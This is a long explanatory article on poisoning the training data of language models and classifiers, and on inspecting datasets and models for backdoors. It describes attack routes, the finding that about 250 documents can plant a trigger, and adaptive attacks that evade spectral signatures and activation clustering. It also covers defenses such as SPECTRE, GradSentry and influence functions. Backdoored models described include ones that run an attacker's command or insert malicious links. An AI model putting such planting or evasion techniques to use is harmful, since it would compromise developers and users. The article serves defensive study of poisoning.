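# Defending against poisoned training data: inspecting the dataset versus inspecting the model

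## Poisoned training data and what a defender can inspect

In data poisoning, an attacker adds or alters training examples so that a model trained on them acquires a behaviour its developer did not intend. The attacker does not have to break into any system, because large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, learn from text that mostly comes from strangers, and an attacker can write some of that text to influence the model. A defender can inspect the training examples or the finished model for signs of poisoning, but many defenders have only the model.

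### Where outside text enters

A language model is a neural network with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the developer adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a huge corpus of text, most of it web pages. The resulting base model can continue a text but is poor at following requests. Instruction tuning corrects this by training the model on a much smaller set of requests paired with good answers. Developers then commonly use preference data, which are pairs of answers to the same request, one labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected", to train the model to give the sort of answer people want. Fine-tuning means any such further training of an existing model.

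Pretraining is the stage most open to outsiders, since anyone can put up a web page. It is less obvious that planted text will survive the trip into a corpus, because crawlers miss pages and developers throw away most of what they collect. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the odds for one route, the comment sections under web pages. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, the web archive behind most pretraining corpora, and found comments on 3.4% of them. They then put planted comments in place of the real ones in their own copies of the pages. The planted text survived conversion to plain text in 71.9% of cases, and 5.5% of those pages passed the filters that the makers of a recent public corpus use. Multiplying the three figures gives

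0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013,

or a chance of about 0.13% that an attempt on a random page ends up in the training data. At that rate an attacker who wants 250 documents in the corpus must try roughly 190,000 pages, which is within reach of automated commenting. An attacker who tries only pages with comment sections needs far fewer. The estimate is somewhat generous to the attacker, since it counts every page with comments as open to a planted one, and some sites demand an account or delete spam. Other routes fail completely: the same team found that text in automated advertisements never reaches the corpus, because crawlers do not capture it.

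The later training stages use less data, and more of it comes from known suppliers, but those suppliers are still outsiders. Developers pay contractors for examples, download datasets from public repositories, or record a stronger model working on websites that someone else controls. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) treat each of these as an entry point, along with the downloaded base model, which may already carry a planted behaviour. An attacker can poison preference data without writing any text. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes an attack that swaps the "chosen" and "rejected" labels whenever a certain phrase appears in the request.

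### The vocabulary, in one invented example

Suppose a firm assembles 10,000 questions and answers about home repair to tune an assistant. An attacker working as a contractor supplies 50 of them. Each of these questions mentions a copper kettle, and each answer ends by recommending the same shop. The tuned assistant handles ordinary questions well, but when a customer mentions a copper kettle, it recommends that shop.

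This is a backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Here the trigger is a phrase, though it can also be a topic or a situation. The target behaviour, which is what the poisoned model does when the trigger is present, is recommending the shop. Poisoning does not always produce a backdoor. If the attacker had attached the recommendation to questions of every kind, the assistant would have recommended the shop without any trigger, and the firm would probably have noticed.

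The poison rate is the share of training examples that are poisoned, here 50 in 10,000, or 0.5%. Published rates can be hard to compare because researchers use different denominators. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, a rate of 2% means 2% of the examples in which the model refuses a harmful request, so the share of the whole dataset is smaller. The attack success rate is the share of test inputs on which the planted behaviour appears. If the firm asks 200 new questions about copper kettles and 180 answers mention the shop, the attack success rate is 90%. A careful tester also asks questions without the trigger, where a well-made backdoor has no visible effect.

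Suppose the firm runs a detector over its dataset, and it flags 40 of the 50 poisoned examples and 100 of the 9,950 clean ones. Its true positive rate, the share of poisoned examples it flags, is 80%. Its false positive rate, the share of clean examples it flags, is about 1%. Someone could read all 140 flagged examples in an afternoon and would quickly spot the kettles. The same two rates would have very different consequences in a pretraining corpus.

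### About 250 documents, whatever the size of the corpus

Until recently, researchers studying poisoned pretraining data assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of it. This was reassuring for large models, since 0.1% of a very large corpus is more text than most attackers could plant. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They pretrained models from scratch at four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights), on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using a training budget well. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, so the corpora ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each corpus at random positions. They trained three models for each combination, 72 in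 total.

The poisoned data was meant to make a model write normally until it encountered a trigger, the word SUDO in angle brackets, and then produce gibberish. Each poisoned document opened with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The team chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it in a base model without instruction tuning. They measured perplexity, which is high when a text consists of improbable tokens. They compared the model's output on 300 test passages with and without the trigger, and counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

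One hundred poisoned documents did not produce the backdoor in models of any size. With 250, models of every size acquired it, and the increase in perplexity passed 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model on its standard corpus and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model, whose extra clean text did not weaken the attack.

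The same pattern held when Souly and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to teach GPT-3.5-turbo to switch from English to German in response to a trigger. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples brought the attack success rate above 80%, whether the dataset contained 1,000 examples or 100,000.

The small absolute number of poisoned documents makes them hard for a defender to find in a large corpus. Assuming a round average of 1,000 tokens per document, the 260-billion-token corpus holds 260 million documents, of which 250 are poisoned. An inspector who reads 10,000 of them at random has about a 1% chance of seeing a poisoned one. The detector from the home-repair example, with the same true and false positive rates, would flag 200 poisoned documents and 2.6 million clean ones, which is too many for people to review.

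The developer could delete everything the detector flags without reading it and lose only 1% of the corpus. That would leave 50 poisoned documents, fewer than the 100 that failed in the experiments. But poisoned documents take little effort to write, and an attacker who expects the filter and gets 2,500 into the corpus would still have 500 left after filtering. For this reason, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu et al., 2026) argues that filters need to catch nearly all of the poison to be useful. A larger corpus makes defense harder because it gives the attacker more places to plant the same few hundred documents and gives the defender more to search.

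It is less certain how far the result extends. The largest model in the experiments was small by current standards, and gibberish is easy to teach. Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, notes that other teams have found it harder to plant insecure code or to switch off safety training. A backdoor from pretraining also may not last through the later stages. Souly and colleagues mostly erased their language-switching backdoor by training the poisoned models on German questions with English answers, and in GPT-3.5-turbo 50 to 100 such examples made a large difference. They meant this as a stand-in for safety training, which is reasonable for a backdoor that switches off refusals, since developers train refusals anyway. It is a poor stand-in for the copper kettle case, because no developer would think to write the corrective examples. Hu and colleagues have since shown that a backdoor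 planted only in pretraining data, which makes a model run an attacker's command on the user's computer, can survive clean later training. At 2,500 documents it survived only weakly, but that test lowered both the number and the share of poisoned documents, so it does not show which of the two matters for harmful behaviours of this kind.

### Who can inspect what

A defender's options depend on what they can access. The table's rows are ordered roughly from the most access to the least. The reference model in the middle row is a model the defender trusts to be clean, usually the base model from which the suspect model was derived.

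| What the defender holds | Who is usually in this position | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and the means to retrain | The model's developer | Remove suspect examples, train again and see whether the behaviour goes away |
| Training data and weights | An auditor with access to the developer's data, or a researcher studying a fully open model | Examine how the model processes each example, or trace a behaviour back to examples |
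| Weights and a reference model | A firm fine-tuning a downloaded model whose base version is also public | Compare the two models and study what changed |
| Weights alone | The operator of a model hub, for an upload of unknown origin | Search the weights for irregularities, or search for inputs that set off a backdoor |
| Queries alone | An outside auditor of a closed model, or a customer | Ask questions and read the answers |

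A firm that fine-tunes a downloaded model has its own tuning examples and can retrain on them, so for that stage it is as well placed as any developer. For everything that happened before the download, it has only the weights and perhaps a reference model. Comparing the two models helps only if the poison was introduced after their training diverged. If the attacker poisoned the pretraining corpus, both models contain the backdoor and comparing them will not reveal it.

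A hub operator has the problem on a larger scale. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) reports that Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing models, hosts more than two million of them. Many come from intermediaries who compress or repackage other people's models and never had the training data. Three such groups accounted for over 22% of recent downloads. An auditor who can only query the model has the least information, because a good backdoor has no visible effect until the trigger appears, and the auditor does not know the trigger.

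People often describe a model as "open" without saying which of these positions it puts them in. Open weights means that the developer has published the trained parameters, and open data means that it has published the training examples. Outsiders now usually get the weights without the data, which leaves them with the weights and, at best, a reference model. Longpre and colleagues found that, among the most downloaded models on Hugging Face, those with available training data received 79.3% of downloads in 2022 and about 39% in 2025. Some of the best-known publishers of weights disclose little else. DeepSeek scored 32 and Alibaba 26 on the 100 indicators in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Organisations that acquire a model often cannot see what went into it, as Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI)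 Final Report*. This is largely why the US government's TrojAI programme on hidden backdoors concentrated on finished models.

Researchers disagree about how much publishing the training data would help a defender. Hughes, Xing and colleagues call it "easy" (the quotation marks are theirs) to check training data for backdoors. They therefore assume that a competent attacker will keep the data out of reach, for instance by deleting the poisoned examples after training. An attacker inside the developer's organisation or one who uploads a finished model could do this, but a stranger who posted comments on the web could not. Boisvert and colleagues argue that even when developers release a corpus, it is too large and varied to inspect thoroughly in practice.

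## Spectral signatures and activation clustering on labelled data

The first two methods for finding backdoor examples, both from 2018, were designed for a defender who has the training data and can retrain the model on it. They apply to classifiers, which sort each input into one of a fixed set of classes, such as "bird" or "truck", and they need every training example and its label. The original classifiers are tiny by current standards, but researchers still usually compare new filters against both methods, and many later filters are variations on them.

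Both methods rely on a network processing poisoned and clean examples differently, even when they have the same label. Suppose an attacker puts a small mark on photographs of planes, labels them "bird" and adds them to a training set. A network trained on this data will classify both marked planes and real birds as "bird", but it responds to the mark on the planes and to the beaks and feathers of the birds. This difference is hard to find in the photographs, which vary in many other ways. It is much clearer in the network's activations, the numbers computed by its inner layers, because training strengthens whatever helps to predict the label, and the mark predicts it perfectly. The defender can therefore train a model on the suspect data, accept that it may contain a backdoor, and use its activations to find the poisoned examples.

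### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, turned this into a procedure:

1. Train a network on the whole suspect dataset.
2. Take all the examples with one label and record each example's activations in a late layer. Each example is now a point in a space with very many dimensions.
3. Subtract the average of these points from every point, which centres the class on zero.
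4. Find the direction in which the points spread out most. This is the top singular vector of the centred data.
5. Score each example by its squared distance from the centre along that direction.
6. Remove the examples with the highest scores, do the same for every other label, and train a new network from scratch on the rest.

If r_i stands for the activations of example i, r̄ for the class average and v for the direction of greatest spread, the score is

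score_i = ((r_i − r̄) · v)².

Poisoned examples that all lie to one side of a class stretch it in that direction, so the direction of greatest spread tends to point toward them. In one experiment, adding marked planes to the bird class raised the top singular value, which measures this spread, from 1,194 to 1,613. Adding marked cars to the cat class raised it from 1,017 to 1,884.

The defender has to guess an upper limit on the number of poisoned examples. The procedure then removes 1.5 times that many from every class, because the defender does not know which class the attacker chose. Most of the removed examples are therefore clean. With a limit of 250 and ten classes, it removes 3,750 examples, of which at least 3,500 are clean.

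Tran and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. The trigger was either a single pixel, an X shape or an L shape. They added 250 or 500 marked images to the target class, equal to 5% or 10% of its clean images. In the sixteen runs in their main results, the backdoor worked on 74% to 99.9% of marked test images without a defense. One round of removal caught every poisoned image in nine runs. In the worst run it missed 57 of 250, which were too few to sustain the backdoor, and the attack success rate fell from 74% to 2%. In all sixteen runs, the retrained network put marked images in the target class about as often as a network trained only on clean data.

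The same calculation failed on raw pixels, which supports the idea that training amplifies the trigger. The team also merged cats and dogs into a single "pets" class to see whether more natural variety would hide the poison. The procedure still removed every poisoned image from the merged class, though combining two kinds of animal is only a mild test of variety.

### How far apart the poison has to be

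Tran and colleagues also proved a condition under which the scores separate the two groups. Let ε be the poison rate within the class, which must be below one half, and let σ² be an upper bound on the variance of the activations in any direction, for clean and poisoned examples alike. The scores separate the groups almost perfectly if

‖clean mean − poisoned mean‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε.

At a poison rate of 5%, the right-hand side is 120σ², so the two means must be about 11 standard deviations apart. For 250 poisoned examples in a billion, treated as one class, the right-hand side is 24,000,000σ², so the means must be about 4,900 standard deviations apart.

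The poison rate matters because the method uses only the direction of greatest spread. At a poison rate ε, poisoned examples at a distance Δ from the clean mean add ε(1−ε)Δ² to the variance of the class along the line between the two means. When ε is 5% and Δ is 11 standard deviations, this is about 5.7σ², well above the σ² that clean examples can contribute in any direction, so the poison determines the direction of the top singular vector. If there are fewer poisoned examples, each one has to lie further from the clean mean to have the same effect.

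The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the figure of 4,900 is not a measure of the task's real difficulty. The proof uses Chebyshev's inequality, which is very cautious because it holds for distributions of any shape, and Tran and colleagues did not try to improve the factor of 6. If the activations followed a bell curve and the defender already knew the right direction, a gap of about ten standard deviations would be enough to pick 250 poisoned examples out of a billion, with about as many false alarms. The hard part is finding the direction. In a large mixed collection of text, the direction of greatest spread will probably reflect some broad difference, such as whether the text is prose or computer code, and 250 examples will hardly change it.

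### Activation clustering

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) also trains on the suspect data and examines one class at a time, but it sorts the examples into two groups instead of scoring them along a line. It compresses the last hidden layer's activations to ten numbers per example, since distances become less informative in very many dimensions. It then runs k-means with k = 2, which places two centres among the points, assigns each point to the nearer centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing.

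K-means returns two clusters even for a clean class, so the defender still has to decide whether one of them is poisoned. The quickest check is to compare their sizes. In the experiments, clean classes split fairly evenly, at worst 70 to 30, while a class with 15% poison usually split 85 to 15. Another check is the silhouette score, which measures how well two clusters fit the data, but some poisoned classes scored no higher than clean ones. The most reliable check was also the slowest. The defender retrains the network without the suspicious cluster, then uses the new network to classify the removed examples. If the cluster consists of stop signs labelled as speed limits, a network trained without them will tend to classify them as stop signs.

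Chen and colleagues tested activation clustering on three datasets. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they poisoned 10%, 15% or 33% of each class, and the clusters separated clean from poisoned images almost perfectly. With 10% poisoned, clustering the raw images instead of the activations was only 59% accurate. On photographs of traffic signs, with a sticker as the trigger and 15% or 33% of the target class poisoned, activation clustering made no mistakes.

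For the third dataset, which was text, the team added the signature "travelerthehorse" to positive film reviews and labelled them negative, until 10% of the negative class was poisoned. The method again made no mistakes. The smaller cluster held 479 reviews, and an automatic summary of its vocabulary listed the signature beside "good" and "fun". These words are unusual in negative reviews, so a person reading the summary could spot the poisoning without knowing the trigger in advance.

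The poison rates in these tests were high. On the traffic signs, the team could not create a backdoor with 10% or less of the target class poisoned, so the results provide little evidence about an attack that needs only a few examples.

### When poison makes up half of a class

A mark that always accompanies one label could be a trigger or an ordinary feature of the class. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) therefore argues that detecting backdoor examples is ill-defined unless the defender assumes something about the data or the attack. Spectral signatures and activation clustering, both from 2018, need class labels. They also assume that poisoned examples are a minority of their class, that the defender can guess an upper limit on their share, and that they are separated from the clean examples in activation space.

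The limit applies to the poison rate within the target class, which can be far higher than the rate in the whole dataset. Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, tested both methods on CIFAR-10 with 1%, 5% and 10% of the whole training set poisoned. At 5%, activation clustering found 96% of the poison. At 10% it found none, although the backdoor worked on 97% of test images. All the poison went into one of the ten classes, so 10% of the dataset made up half of that class, and Tamang's version of activation clustering ignores any cluster that holds more than 35% of its class.

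The spectral score failed at the same point. It ranked a random poisoned image above a random clean one 54.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. This happens because when half the class is poisoned, the class average lies midway between the poisoned and clean images, so both groups are equally far from it.

An earlier test on speech had the same problem. In *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks*, Thebaud, Joshi and colleagues (2023) used a classifier that sorts one-second recordings of spoken words into commands, such as "left" and "stop", and a large class of miscellaneous words. They added a quiet clap to 10% of the miscellaneous recordings and relabelled them "left". Activation clustering removed 4% of the poisoned recordings and 24% of the clean ones. Spectral signatures removed 70% of the poisoned recordings, but also 43% of the clean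 ones. The attack still succeeded more than 99% of the time when the classifier was retrained after either defence.

These poor results come from a set-up outside what either method was designed for. The miscellaneous class is so large that poisoning 10% of it added about 5,400 recordings to the "left" class, which had only 3,577 clean ones. Poison therefore made up 60% of the target class. Thebaud and colleagues suggest that the methods failed partly because of this high proportion and partly because the trigger is quiet and overlays the sound instead of replacing part of it. Poisoning on this scale is also easy to catch by hand, since about six in ten random recordings labelled "left" would be of some other word.

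The same team's proposed defense did much better. They trained a network on the recordings without labels, grouped similar recordings into 1,000 clusters, and discarded every recording whose label differed from the majority in its cluster. A refined version removed 99.7% of the poison and 5.5% of the clean data, which cut the attack success rate to 0.25%. Training without labels didn't teach the network that a clap means "left", so the mislabelled recordings stayed close to similar ones. The defense relies on the poison being mislabelled, so an attacker who can succeed with correct labels would evade it.

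### Poison that does not stand apart

Spectral signatures can also fail when there is too little poison. *SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) repeated the single-pixel attack on CIFAR-10 with pictures of trucks labelled as deer. With 500 poisoned images, the defense reduced the attack success rate from 94% to almost nothing. With 250, the rate was still 88% after the defense. With 125, the defense raised it from 63% to 83% because it discarded clean images and kept the poison. Tran and colleagues had removed most or all of the poison at 250 with other marks and pairs of classes, so the amount of poison at which the method fails depends on the details of the attack.

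Hayase and colleagues traced the failure to the clean images, whose activations vary far more in some directions than in others. The difference between clean and poisoned images often lies in a direction with little natural variation, so the top singular vector misses it. Their remedy, called whitening, rescales the activations so that the clean images vary equally in every direction, which makes the poison the most conspicuous source of variation.

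Whitening requires the mean and covariance of the clean images, but the defender does not know which images are clean. SPECTRE therefore uses robust estimators, which stay accurate when a small share of the data is corrupt. It first reduces the activations to a moderate number of dimensions, because 5,000 images per class are too few to estimate the covariance of 4,096 dimensions. After whitening, it scores each image along several directions at once, which helps when an attacker splits the poison among different triggers. In nine variants of the pixel attack, with one to three triggers and 125 to 500 poisoned images, the attack success rate after SPECTRE was at most 0.2%.

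These results concern attackers who do not know what defense they face. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) showed in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, published the same year as the two original methods, that a better-informed attacker can evade filters that look for anomalies. If a filter discards points that are far from their nearest neighbours, the attacker can place several poisoned points close together so that each makes the others look normal. For filters that depend on broader statistics, they computed poisoned points that do as much damage as possible while staying within the filter's limits. With 3% poisoned data, they raised a spam detector's error from 3% to 24% despite the filters.

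Koh and colleagues' attack does not transfer directly to the two methods above. They studied simple linear classifiers and aimed to increase errors in general, without a backdoor. One of their five filters also uses singular vectors, but it discards points that lie far outside the main directions of the data, while Tran and colleagues discard points that lie far along the top direction. Koh and colleagues' warning still applies, however: an attacker can coordinate the poisoned examples, whereas ordinary outliers arise independently.

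*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested spectral signatures against an attack whose trigger does not appear in the training images. The defender knew which class was poisoned and could flag 135 of its images. The class had 800 images, including 100 poisoned ones, but for most pairs of classes spectral signatures found none of the poisoned images.

Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, found a way for an attacker who controls only the data to make poisoned examples resemble clean ones inside a network that someone else trains. Chen and colleagues had seen no obvious way to do this. In the standard attack, every training image with the trigger has the target label, so the network learns to rely on the trigger alone. Qi and colleagues put the trigger on some additional images and left the correct labels on those. To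 fit both sets, the network has to use the trigger together with the rest of the picture, which draws the activations of poisoned and clean images closer together.

This alone would weaken the backdoor, so they used faint or partial triggers in the training images and saved the full trigger for the attack itself. The partial triggers also differed from image to image, so the poisoned examples did not form a single cluster. The table shows the share of poison that three defenses removed from CIFAR-10 when 150 images had the trigger and a false label.

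| Defense | Six earlier attacks | Adapted attack, trigger blended into the image | Adapted attack, trigger as a patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 54–98% | 13% | 10% |
| Activation clustering | 0–100% | 0% | 0% |
| SPECTRE | 96–100% | 7% | 0% |

After SPECTRE and retraining, the two adapted attacks still worked on 69% and 95% of test images. But adapting the blended attack lowered its success rate from 89% to 77%, and the defenses began to detect both adapted attacks again at around 1,000 poisoned images. Clean and poisoned activations also still differed somewhat, which a better method might exploit. Staying below that number of poisoned images would hardly limit an attacker, however, if a few hundred examples are enough, as the pretraining experiments of Souly and colleagues suggest.

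### Text without classes

The film reviews show that these methods can work on labelled text. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) also applies the spectral procedure one label at a time, to models of computer code. A chatbot's training data has no such labels. In the home-repair dataset with the copper kettles, for example, each of the 10,000 questions has its own answer rather than a class label.

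The defender could treat the whole dataset as one class. The activations would then also vary with topic, length and tone, and any of these could determine the direction of greatest spread instead of the poison. At the resulting poison rate of 0.5%, Tran and colleagues' condition requires a gap of about 35 standard deviations. Sorting the questions by topic first would help with the kettle questions, because most of them would end up in a kitchen group and raise the poison rate there. It would not help against a trigger that fits any topic, such as an unusual way of saying thank you.

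Class labels also provide a contrast that ordinary text lacks. A marked image of a plane labelled as a bird stands out from the real birds in that class. An answer that explains how to descale a kettle and then recommends a shop has no labelled class to stand out from, and it may be good advice. Filters later failed to clean Phantom Transfer, a poisoned dataset of open-ended text.

A language model's output is a further obstacle, because the model produces a score for every token in its vocabulary at each step of the answer, whereas a classifier produces one score per class. Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining*, point out that this rules out the many defenses that use class scores. Methods based on activations can still run, and CUBE, a descendant of activation clustering, did fairly well in their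 tests. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model, on trivia questions, 10% of which had a trigger and an answer ending in a malicious link. Removing the examples that CUBE flagged reduced the attack success rate from 99% to zero and the share of correct answers from 63% to 60%.

The loss in accuracy probably comes from CUBE's false positives. In *GradSentry*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran CUBE on a similar dataset, again with 10% poison, and it caught every poisoned example. Based on the accuracy scores they report, about two-thirds of the examples it flagged were clean. Lower poison rates make this worse. In *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models* (2025), the false positive rate of clustering on its own rose markedly as the poison rate fell from 5% to 1%. That experiment used a sample of 10,000 translation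 pairs because the full dataset did not fit in memory, and the memory clustering needs grows faster than the number of examples.

The last difficulty is compute, because both 2018 methods train a model to find the poison and then train another without it. Training twice takes little compute for a CIFAR-10 classifier and is manageable for fine-tuning, but it is infeasible for most pretraining runs. Wu et al. and Zhao et al. avoid the extra training run by examining gradients, the changes that each example would make to the weights of a model that has not yet trained on the suspect data.

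## Influence and gradient filters on instruction-tuning data

An example's gradient measures how much the model's loss, its error on that example, would change if each weight changed slightly. Zhao and colleagues' filter, GradSentry, scores each example's gradient on its own, while Wu and colleagues' filter, GraCeFul, sorts the gradients into groups. Influence functions also use gradients, but they start from a particular behaviour of a trained model and estimate how much each example contributed to it.

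### Scoring one gradient at a time

GradSentry uses only the gradient of the output layer, the last matrix of weights, which converts the model's internal state into a score for every token in its vocabulary. For a text of T tokens, this gradient is a sum with one term per token:

∇L = Σ (p_t − e_t) h_tᵀ, for t = 1 to T.

Here h_t is the internal state at position t, p_t is the list of probabilities the model gave to each possible next token, and e_t has a 1 for the token that actually came next and zeros elsewhere. A token that the model predicted well adds almost nothing to the sum. The procedure is then:

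1. Compute the gradient for one example, using a model that has not trained on the suspect data. To save time, keep only the first eighth of the rows and columns. For Llama-2-7B this leaves a matrix of 4,000 by 512.
2. Split the matrix into separate directions by singular value decomposition, which assigns each direction a size, its singular value. Keep the 16 largest.
3. Divide these values by their sum to get shares s_1 to s_16, and compute the spectral entropy, −Σ s_j log s_j / log 16.
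4. When every example has a score, draw a smooth curve of how common each score is. Find the peaks nearest 0 and 1, and set the threshold at the lowest point between them. If there are no two clear peaks, use 0.7.
5. Remove every example above the threshold.

The score is 0 if the whole gradient points in one direction, 0.5 if it is split equally among four directions, 0.75 for eight, and 1 for all 16. Zhao and colleagues expect poisoned examples to score higher because a clean example mostly reinforces what the pretrained model already does, whereas a poisoned one must also teach the model to link the trigger to a new output.

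GraCeFul takes the same kind of gradients, converts them to the frequency domain, compresses them and clusters them. It treats the smaller cluster as poisoned, so, like activation clustering, it assumes that poisoned examples are a minority.

### What the two gradient filters caught

The main tests used Llama-2-7B and four question-answering datasets, with 3,401 training examples in WebQA and 5,000 in each of the others. Zhao and colleagues poisoned 10% of each dataset with one of four triggers: rare tokens such as "cf", an irrelevant sentence about a 3D movie, trigger words in several parts of the prompt at once, or a question rewritten in the style of the Bible. Each trigger was meant to make the model end its answer by inviting the user to click a malicious link.

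Without a defense, the attack success rate ranged from 50% to 99.5%. GradSentry reduced it to zero in all sixteen combinations of dataset and trigger. The table gives the ranges across the four triggers. The false positive rates on poisoned data are derived from the paper's accuracy scores.

| Dataset | Poison caught by GradSentry | Clean examples GradSentry flagged | Poison caught by GraCeFul | Flagged when nothing was poisoned: GradSentry | Flagged when nothing was poisoned: GraCeFul |
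|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA | 100% | 8–10% | 89–90% | 10.6% | 47.5% |
| FreebaseQA | 100% | under 0.1% | 100% | 0.1% | 4.3% |
| CoQA | 100% | under 0.1% | 99–100% | 0.1% | 22.4% |
| NQ | 100% | 0.5–0.6% | 98–100% | 0.6% | 8.3% |

GraCeFul was the more precise of the two on the poisoned datasets, with almost no false positives. On WebQA it missed 35 to 39 of the 340 poisoned examples, too few to sustain the backdoor. When a dataset contains no poison, however, clustering still produces a smaller group and GraCeFul discards it, which can remove almost half of the data. This is a serious drawback because a developer does not know in advance whether a dataset is poisoned.

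GradSentry also caught all the poison at every poison rate from 1% to 90%, while GraCeFul's accuracy collapsed once poisoned examples became the majority. Even the 1% rate meant 34 to 50 poisoned examples among a few thousand. Six other language models showed a similar gap between clean and poisoned scores, though the best threshold ranged from about 0.70 to 0.80. Choosing the threshold automatically is fragile. With gradients from a middle layer instead, the automatic threshold flagged every example, even though a better threshold on the same scores would have separated clean from poisoned examples almost completely.

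A larger reason for doubt is that the sixteen combinations vary the trigger but all teach the model to write the same sentence. Answers to trivia questions are usually a few words long, and the link in that sentence adds a string of tokens that the model does not expect. Each of those tokens adds a term to the gradient, which tends to spread the gradient over more directions whether or not the example contains a trigger. GradSentry may therefore be partly detecting that poisoned answers are longer and more unusual than the others. That difference would be much smaller in the home-repair dataset, where a clean answer may run to several paragraphs and a poisoned one ends by naming a shop.

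Zhao and colleagues tested an attacker who knows how the filter works and who put harmless sentences before the question and part of the correct answer before the link, hoping to make the gradient look ordinary. GradSentry still caught every poisoned example, but the examples all kept the link. The team acknowledges that a stronger attacker could search directly for poisoned text with low entropy, and leaves that test to future work.

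### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how a model's output would change if one training example had more or less weight. Measuring the exact effect of removing each example would require retraining the model once per example. The influence function uses a formula to estimate the effect without retraining.

Suppose training has found the weights with the lowest total loss, and the developer then gives one example, z, a little extra weight ε. The best weights move slightly, by −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z). To see what this does to a particular output, multiply the movement by the gradient of the loss on that output. Dividing by ε gives

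influence of z = −∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

The last factor, ∇L(z), is the gradient of the training example and shows which weights the example would change. The first, ∇L(test), is the gradient of the output under investigation and shows which weights matter for that output. Between them is the inverse of the Hessian, H, a matrix that describes how sharply the total loss curves in every direction. A single example can move the weights a long way in directions where the loss is nearly flat, but hardly at all where it curves sharply, because there the rest of the data keeps them from moving far.

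In the copper kettle case, the test output would be a question about a copper kettle followed by the recommendation of the shop. If a training example z has a strongly negative influence, giving it more weight lowers the loss on this answer and so makes the model more likely to give it. The 50 poisoned examples should have the most negative scores.

Influence is hard to compute because the Hessian of a model with 7 billion weights has about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, too many to store. The standard solution is an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats each layer separately and builds its part of the Hessian from two much smaller matrices. For a layer of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, this replaces about 280 trillion entries with about 34 million. According to *IF-GUIDE* (2025), which uses influence to make models less toxic, EK-FAC makes the calculation efficient enough for models with billions of weights.

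An approximation that takes less computation drops the Hessian and measures how closely the two gradients align. LESS, a widely used method of this type, computes gradients only for a small set of added weights, then compresses those gradients. Another method also drops the gradients. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) shows that under some strong simplifications, the formula reduces to comparing an example's activations with a direction that represents a trait, such as malice. The paper calls this a vector filter.

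The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum and that the change in weight is tiny. Neither is true when a developer fine-tunes a language model for an epoch or two and then deletes a tenth of the data. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates for language models only weakly matched the real effect of removing or reweighting data. The estimates can also vary with randomness in training. In *f-INE* (2025), Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits twice, changing only the order of two examples. One of the two had a high influence when it came early in training and a much lower influence when it came later.

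### Tracing and screening

These methods can be used for tracing or screening. In tracing, the developer has a bad output and wants to know which training examples caused it. In screening, the developer has no bad output and wants to know whether a dataset contains poisoned examples. Influence functions suit tracing, since the formula cannot be computed without a test output. GradSentry and GraCeFul are screening methods. The distinction matters for backdoors because a developer who has never seen the trigger has no bad output to trace.

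Tracing works unevenly even when the bad output is known. Panda and colleagues added 50 biased instructions about Joe Biden to LIMA, an instruction-tuning set of about 1,000 examples, and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on the result. The biased answers were subtle. One described Biden's international initiatives accurately but added that critics saw them as mostly for show. They then used ten test questions about Biden to rank all the training examples. LESS, which averages gradient similarity over the course of training, ranked 44% of the biased instructions in the top fifth, compared with the 20% expected from a random order.

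The paper's own method, f-INE, ranked just over 60% of the 50 biased instructions in the top fifth. It compares the whole spread of similarities for training batches that contain an example with the spread for batches that don't. This helped with examples that mattered strongly at a few moments but hardly at all on average. A developer who deleted the top fifth would still keep up to 20 of the biased instructions, and would keep only 80-odd percent of the good ones.

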